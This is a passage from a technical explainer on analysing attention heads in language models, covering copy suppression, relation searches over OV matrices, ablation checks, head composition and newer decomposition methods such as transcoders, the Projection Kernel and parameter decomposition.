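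A head can score well on this ablation without being a copy suppressor. L10H7's 76.9% was the highest figure, but the ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads. The score also depends on the measure, since the ablation preserved 82% of L10H7's average effect on loss but only 45% of the average size of its effect on each prediction. L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them, and these cases cancel out in the average effect on loss. The QK part of the ablation uses the real attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues instead recomputed attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after allowing for related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token. Their account of when the head attends is therefore less complete than their account of what it writes.

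L10H7 helps GPT-2 resist false statements in a prompt, such as the claim that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and some researchers had thought that such heads recall facts. In a later replication, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) also gave the models true statements. Strengthening the heads could suppress those too, which supports the more general explanation, copy suppression.

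### Searching a whole model for a relation

Elhelo and Geva turned the single-head test into a search over all heads. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), needs no run of the model. For a relation such as country to capital, it takes a list of pairs (s, t), for instance (France, Paris), and computes for each head

    relation score = share of pairs in which t is among the k largest entries in column s

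To search for suppression, Elhelo and Geva used the k most negative entries instead. They set k to 10 for most relations, and to 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary contains more variants of each word. For copying, they used the stricter values of 1 and 3. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

That threshold is low. With the 32 country–capital pairs available for Pythia, a head needs only five correct capitals to pass. Elhelo and Geva gave the threshold some support by running the test on random matrices with the same mean and spread of entries as the trained ones. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. But the random matrices had full rank, which a real OV matrix never has, so multiplying a random W_O by a random W_V would have made a closer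 comparison.

They searched for 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama-3.1. The relations covered facts, grammar, translation and simple operations on words. Most of the heads that passed were in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 36% of them suppressed at least one relation. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads that passed had relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. In GPT-2 small, the search recovered all three name movers and both negative name movers. It also found 21 other heads that copy names, six of which Wang and colleagues had already identified as backup name movers.

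### Do the scores predict what the heads write?

Elhelo and Geva next gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded each head's output at the last word. They computed the relation score again from these outputs and correlated it, across heads, with the score from the weights. They did this once with the head's attention restricted to the word itself, and once with its normal attention:

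| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, word alone | Llama-3.1 8B, in context | Pythia 12B, word alone | Pythia 12B, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Occupation to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

With attention restricted, the test mainly checks whether the effective embedding is a good substitute for the vector the head actually reads. The score drops further in context largely because a head can't copy a name it isn't attending to. One head in GPT-2 small can copy names, with a score of 0.88 computed from its weights, but whether it does depends on the prompt. Its outputs scored only 0.23 on the "document" prompt and 0.92 on a prompt that listed names and repeated each one.

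The method can only list pairs in which both words are single tokens. For 11 relations, Elhelo and Geva also tested source words that the tokeniser splits up. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation with the heads' outputs was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower, so this limit matters less for inputs than one might expect. Outputs are a harder problem, because there may be no list of next tokens that describes a head that handles positions or idioms, or prepares information for a later layer. This may be why few heads are recognised in early layers, so the low count doesn't show that the other heads there do nothing.

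### Do the models need these heads?

To test whether the heads matter, Elhelo and Geva set their outputs to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is". They removed heads in order of relation score and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random heads. They also measured accuracy on control tasks that involve other relations. A selection of the results shows how far they vary:

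| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95, 0.97 |
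| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

The country-to-capital result is the clearest. Removing the heads left Pythia 12B completely unable to name capitals, but it kept its other abilities. The experiment removed 75 heads, though, and only 31 of the model's heads had passed the 15% threshold for that relation, so it doesn't show that those 31 alone are responsible for the ability. The comparative result is less specific because performance on the control tasks also fell. In the two Llama rows, removing the heads didn't reduce performance. Those heads may well write Spanish words or pronouns when they attend to the right source, but the models could do these tasks without them.

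The random baseline could also be stricter. Relation heads cluster in the middle and upper layers, while the random heads came from anywhere in the model. Drawing the random heads from the same layers would rule out the explanation that those layers are simply more sensitive to damage.

### Finding a function without a list of pairs

A search for 20 relations misses the twenty-first. Dar and colleagues had earlier looked for functions by reading the largest entries in the whole table. Long embedding vectors inflate those entries, just as they do on the diagonal, and the entries may all come from a handful of source tokens. Elhelo and Geva instead ask which tokens a head acts on most strongly for their size:

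    saliency of token t = ‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖

where e_t is the token's embedding. For the three-token head worked out earlier, the saliency is about 1.41 for A and for B, and 0 for C, which the head ignores. The choice makes a large difference. In GPT-2 xl, the entries found through saliency had almost no overlap with the largest entries in the table.

GPT-4o was asked to describe any pattern in what each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B writes. For each head, it received the 30 most salient tokens and the five tokens that each one promotes most. It reported a pattern for 62% of the heads. One head in Pythia maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year", a function that nobody had listed in advance. Five graduate students checked 272 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. In 87% of the errors, GPT-4o had reported a pattern that the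 students couldn't see. Its descriptions are best treated as hypotheses, each of which still needs to be tested on a list of pairs.

### The order of the checks

A reader who meets a claim that some head performs some function should look for three checks, in increasing order of cost.

1. **Weights.** The paper should test the function on a list of pairs fixed in advance, or on the whole vocabulary, and state its choice of embedding and k. It should run the same test on random weights of the same shape. Weights alone aren't enough even when the result is strong. A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread points out that models pack many features into few dimensions, which can create weights between features that are mere interference. A low-rank table over a whole vocabulary has plenty of room for such accidents.

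2. **Outputs on real text.** The text should be ordinary text, not prompts written to bring out the function. The paper should report how often the head does what its weights predict when it attends to a suitable token, and what it does the rest of the time.

3. **Ablation.** Removing the head should damage the task that needs the function. Removing random heads should not, and neither should control tasks suffer. Averages make a better replacement than zeros, because later layers may rely on a head's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros for what they thought was this reason. If the paper claims to have explained a head completely, it should also run the reverse test, keeping only the proposed mechanism, and report the same figure for other heads.

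A small drop after ablation is hard to interpret because other heads can compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, backup heads began copying the name instead. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and the other negative head accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads in this task, because they no longer had a prediction to suppress. An analyst should check whether later heads changed what they wrote before concluding that a head is unimportant.

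## When several heads share the work

The full OV circuit has tokens at both ends, so a head that prepares information for a later layer can look empty in it.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and every embedding and unembedding vector lies along the first. One head reads the first coordinate and writes to the second. A later head reads the second and writes to the first:

    W_OV(first) = | 0  0 |      W_OV(second) = | 0  1 |
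                  | 1  0 |                     | 0  0 |

Each head's full OV circuit is zero everywhere. The first head writes to a coordinate that the unembedding ignores, and the second reads a coordinate that every embedding leaves at zero. Together, though, they copy:

    W_OV(second) W_OV(first) = | 1  0 |
                               | 0  0 |

### Virtual heads

V-composition happens when a later head's value vector picks up what an earlier head wrote, so that the later head moves the same information a second time. Write A(1) and A(2) for the two attention patterns. The first head takes information from position k to position j, and the second takes it on from j to i:

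    Σ_j A(2)_ij W_OV(second) Σ_k A(1)_jk W_OV(first) x_k
        = Σ_k (A(2) A(1))_ik  W_OV(second) W_OV(first) x_k

The result has the same form as a single head, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is A(2)A(1) and its OV matrix is W_OV(second) W_OV(first). If position i attends to j with weight 0.5 in the second head, and j attends to k with weight 0.8 in the first, the route from i to k through j has weight 0.4. Two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no single heads that attended two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already serve that purpose.

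An earlier head's output can also enter a later head's query (Q-composition) or key (K-composition), which changes where the later head attends. This effect passes through the later head's softmax, so a product of the two heads' matrices can't describe it. Induction heads depend on K-composition with a previous-token head.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and 380,160 chains of three. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads might suit small jobs, such as tracking the tense of a passage, that would waste a whole 64-dimensional head. To find out whether virtual heads mattered in their two-layer model, they measured the loss with and without them:

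1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream. The loss now comes from the direct path alone.
3. Run it a third time, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Those heads read only embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and single heads, without virtual ones.
4. Compare this with the loss of the full model. The difference is the contribution of all the virtual heads together.

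The difference was small. Elhage and colleagues concluded that an analysis of this model could leave virtual heads out, though they thought larger models might use them more.

### The composition measure and its correction

Running that procedure on a large model says nothing about which pairs of heads matter. For that, Elhage and colleagues proposed a ratio computed from the weights:

    V-composition = ‖W_OV(second) W_OV(first)‖ / (‖W_OV(second)‖ ‖W_OV(first)‖)

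Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula for K-composition uses the second head's W_QK in place of its W_OV, and the formula for Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK.

The ratio can reach 1 only if each matrix essentially acts along a single direction. Two GPT-2 small heads that use all 64 of their dimensions equally, with those dimensions perfectly aligned, score 0.125. Unrelated random matrices score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted such a random baseline and found that most pairs of heads fell below it, and that only K-composition with one first-layer head stood out.

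They later found an error in this result. Their software sped up calculations on low-rank matrices by reordering products, as in the eigenvalue shortcut for the copying score. AB and BA have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues, but they needn't have the same norm. Take A = (1, 0) as a column and B = (0, 1) as a row:

    AB = | 0  1 |      BA = 0×1 + 1×0 = 0
         | 0  0 |

AB and BA both have trace 0 and no nonzero eigenvalues, but AB has norm 1 and BA has norm 0. The software had moved matrices from one end of the product to the other as if this preserved the norm. The resulting number was large for the particular query-key match that an induction head needs, and it filtered out other kinds of composition.

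In the corrected figure, the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads is as strong as before. Two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The error affected only that figure. The finding about virtual heads also rests on the loss measurements, which don't use the norm.

A correct shortcut does exist. Write C for the 64 × 64 matrix W_V(second) W_O(first). Then

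    ‖W_OV(second) W_OV(first)‖² = trace( W_O(second)^T W_O(second) · C · W_V(first) W_V(first)^T · C^T )

and every factor separated by a dot is 64 × 64.

### Reading a head without tokens

In larger models, the ratio is a poor guide to which heads interact. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on pairs of GPT-2 small heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. Each of these heads has 64 dimensions, and if one passes a signal to a later head through only one or two of them, the other dimensions can mask that signal in the ratio.

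Merullo and colleagues therefore split each matrix with singular value decomposition, which writes the OV matrix as a sum of simple parts:

    W_OV = Σ_k s_k u_k v_k^T

Each part reads how much of the direction v_k the source vector contains, multiplies this by the strength s_k, and writes the result along u_k. The v_k are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u_k. A GPT-2 small head has at most 64 parts. Unlike an eigenvector, a part can read one direction and write another. The matrix AB above has no nonzero eigenvalues, but it has one singular value of 1, whose part reads the second coordinate and writes to the first. The calculation doesn't involve tokens, so it works for a head at any depth.

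Merullo and colleagues returned to the task in which GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Inhibition heads use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. One part of the inhibition head L8H6 had a Q-composition score with the name mover L9H9 that was five standard deviations above the average for the head's other 63 parts. The duplicate-token head L3H0 passed its signal to the inhibition heads by V-composition, mainly through two parts. Merullo and colleagues found no such low-dimensional channel for K-composition.

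They then tested the channels in the running model. Deleting an inhibition head's strongest part generally reduced L9H9's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, but had little effect for L7H3. Replacing an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the vector u_k for that part could switch L9H9's attention from one name to the other. The multiple determined whether L9H9 avoided the first or second name, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a position in a list, which a table of tokens could not have shown.

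In another task, GPT-2 small had to name the object missing from the second copy of a shuffled list. Merullo and colleagues set three of these parts to values chosen for the position of the correct answer, which raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. They had to know where the answer was to choose those values, so the result is evidence about what the parts control, not a way to improve the model at the task.

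The sign of each pair of singular vectors is arbitrary. If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their vectors into each other, so only the plane they span is well defined. Many recent models use position embeddings that rotate queries and keys. These embeddings prevent the Q- and K-composition calculations in this form, but they do not affect the OV matrix.

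### The Projection Kernel

A different remedy is to ignore strengths altogether. The 2021 ratio gives most weight to directions with large singular values, so a strong match in a few directions can outweigh a broad one. It can also change a lot when an analyst folds layer normalisation into the weights. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare only the subspaces. For V-composition, these are the 64-dimensional space that the earlier head's W_O writes to and the one that the later head's W_V reads from. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two spaces, then

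    Projection Kernel = ‖U^T U′‖² = Σ_i cos² θ_i

where the θ_i are the angles between the spaces. The result is 64 if the spaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs by each measure and checked how early the ranking reached 36 heads with known roles, mostly from the Mary-and-John task. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, where higher is better. They also tried Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely one weight matrix can be rotated onto another:

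| Measure | GPT-2 small, average of Q, K and V | GPT-2 small, V only | BLOOM-560M, V only | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, V only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.395 | 0.289 | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| 2021 ratio | 0.265 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.428 | 0.169 | 0.084 |

A random ranking of the GPT-2 small pairs would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels. On average, the 2021 ratio does little better than chance on this test, and the Projection Kernel does clearly better. But most of the kernel's advantage is in Q- and K-composition. For V-composition, which matters most to an OV analysis, the kernel scores only slightly above chance in GPT-2 small and below the 2021 ratio in Qwen2.

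The test is also narrow. A measure scores well if it ranks labelled heads highly, whether or not the two heads in a pair interact, and scores worse if it picks out real connections that serve other tasks. Even a perfect overlap shows only that the later head could read what the earlier one writes. The measure leaves out the earlier head's W_V and the later head's W_O, so an analyst can't use it to determine what the pair would do.

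### Adding heads together

Heads in the same layer can also share a job. If several of them attend equally to the same token, their combined output is the sum of their OV matrices applied to that token's vector. They act like one head with a larger dimension, and an analyst can analyze the sum instead of each matrix separately.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, summed the OV matrices of several heads in models that take images as well as text. They placed random words on photographs, asked the models to transcribe them, and ranked heads by how strongly each one's output promoted the right word. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% with their averages left the models unable to transcribe, while removing as many random heads from late layers did less damage. They then summed the OV matrices of the top 10% across layers and applied the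 result to the model's internal vectors for parts of an image with no text. After unembedding, a patch of cloud gave "cloud", even when the vector came from the start of the language model.

The summed matrix also located objects in images somewhat better than unembedding the vectors directly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, its average overlap with the true region was 0.190, compared with 0.161 for direct unembedding and 0.167 for a sum over random heads. The sum treats every head as attending equally to the same vector, even if the vector comes from a later layer than the head. Because it leaves out the QK circuits, it shows what the heads could extract from a vector, not what they do extract on a given prompt.

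### From tokens to features

Singular vectors give at most 64 perpendicular directions per head, but a model may represent many more properties, in directions that aren't perpendicular. An analyst can instead multiply the OV matrix by matrices whose rows or columns correspond to identifiable parts of the model, such as tokens or neurons. If W_in holds the input weights of an MLP layer, then W_in W_OV W_E shows how much attending to each token excites or inhibits each neuron in that layer. Neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers train a second network to find features that are easier to name.

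In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described such a network for attention, the multitoken transcoder. It learns to reproduce an attention layer's output in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual vector at each source position and computes how active each feature is there.
2. Each feature moves to other positions along its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's real heads.
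3. A decoder turns the features that arrive at each destination into an output vector.

Each feature reads from one direction and writes to another, like a rank-one component of an OV matrix, but it can use several heads. Some features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do because attention weights are never negative.

To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version that tied each feature to one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and the features made less sense on inspection. They also trained networks on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. One network trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate networks with the same error, which suggests that some jobs are spread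 across layers too.

Jermyn and colleagues found that features sharing an attention pattern formed clusters of every size. They had expected two groups, with skip-trigrams moving one dimension of information and induction moving many. Features learned without regard to attention were also harder to interpret once heads moved them. The researchers took this as a sign that models jointly learn where to move information and what to move, so studying the OV circuit alone may miss part of the structure. They presented all of this as preliminary.

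The transcoder keeps the linear form of the OV circuit once the attention patterns are known. However, its unit of analysis is no longer the individual head, and it only approximates the layer. It also doesn't explain the QK side, because it uses the attention patterns of the real heads. Jermyn and colleagues said their biggest remaining problem was explaining why models attend where they do.

### Splitting the weights themselves

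A team led by the interpretability company Goodfire decomposed the model's own weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they took a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Singular value decomposition does the same, but here the parts needn't be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. Training pushes them towards three goals:

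- The parts add up to the original matrix.
- Any one input needs as few of them as possible.
- The model's output stays nearly the same when the unneeded parts are removed in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage.

The team applied this to each layer's query, key, value and output matrices with all the heads joined, so a part could belong to one head or to several. In the model's second attention layer, the query matrix had 15 parts in use, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97. One value part responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to words about position in time. Every query and key part spanned more than one head, and the value and output parts were spread similarly.

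Weight in several heads doesn't prove that those heads work together, so the team tested one case. Several heads in this layer attend to the previous token, one of them with about 60% of its attention. One query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token, favoured recent tokens in many of the heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. This is good evidence that these heads share a QK mechanism.

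The team also tested whether the heads move the same information. They compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read, giving more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary, and the subspaces they write to. Compared with random matrices, the overlap was about the same or slightly lower for reading, and about the same or slightly higher for writing. So heads that attend to the same token may carry different parts of its vector, which would let the layer move more information than one head could. But the team called these effects "very weak". Random subspaces of a large space overlap little anyway, so "largely distinct" here means that the overlap is close to chance.

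This approach preserves the algebra of both circuits. Within each head, the OV matrix becomes a sum over pairs of value parts and output parts, with one number per pair for how strongly the value part feeds the output part. As with the transcoder, the head is no longer the natural unit. The decomposition also requires a separate training run, and the team has demonstrated it here only on a small model.

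### Training heads to be legible

The last option is to change the model before training. The simplest design in *Legible-by-Construction* gives every value coordinate the same fixed scale by passing it through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

    v_j = σ(W_V x_j)

Each coordinate can then act as a detector, with a value near 1 when some property is present and near 0 otherwise. Extra penalties during training push values towards zero, towards either end of the range, or both. W_O stays unconstrained. An earlier attempt to tie the head's output to the vocabulary failed because the heads learned to write the same thing regardless of their input.

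In 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, 38% to 62% of value coordinates, depending on the design and the penalties, varied with context and were close to 0 or 1 on most tokens. Roughly half of those had a clear meaning, such as abstract nouns or words about business. The rest responded to a mixture of things.

The drop in performance depends on how many heads use the sigmoid. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 109.4, where lower is better. Perplexity was between 110.0 and 149.1 with the sigmoid in half the heads, and between 146.2 and 209.6 with it in every head. Accuracy fell from 25.4% to between 21.4% and 23.1% when every head had the sigmoid. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little, but perplexity was at least a third higher in all three versions that changed every head.

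The design still separates where a head attends from what it moves, and it makes the value readable. But these heads have no OV matrix, because the sigmoid between W_V and W_O prevents any single linear map from taking the source vector to the head's output. The copying score, the singular vectors and the product that defines a virtual head all depend on that map, so none of them applies to these heads without changes.
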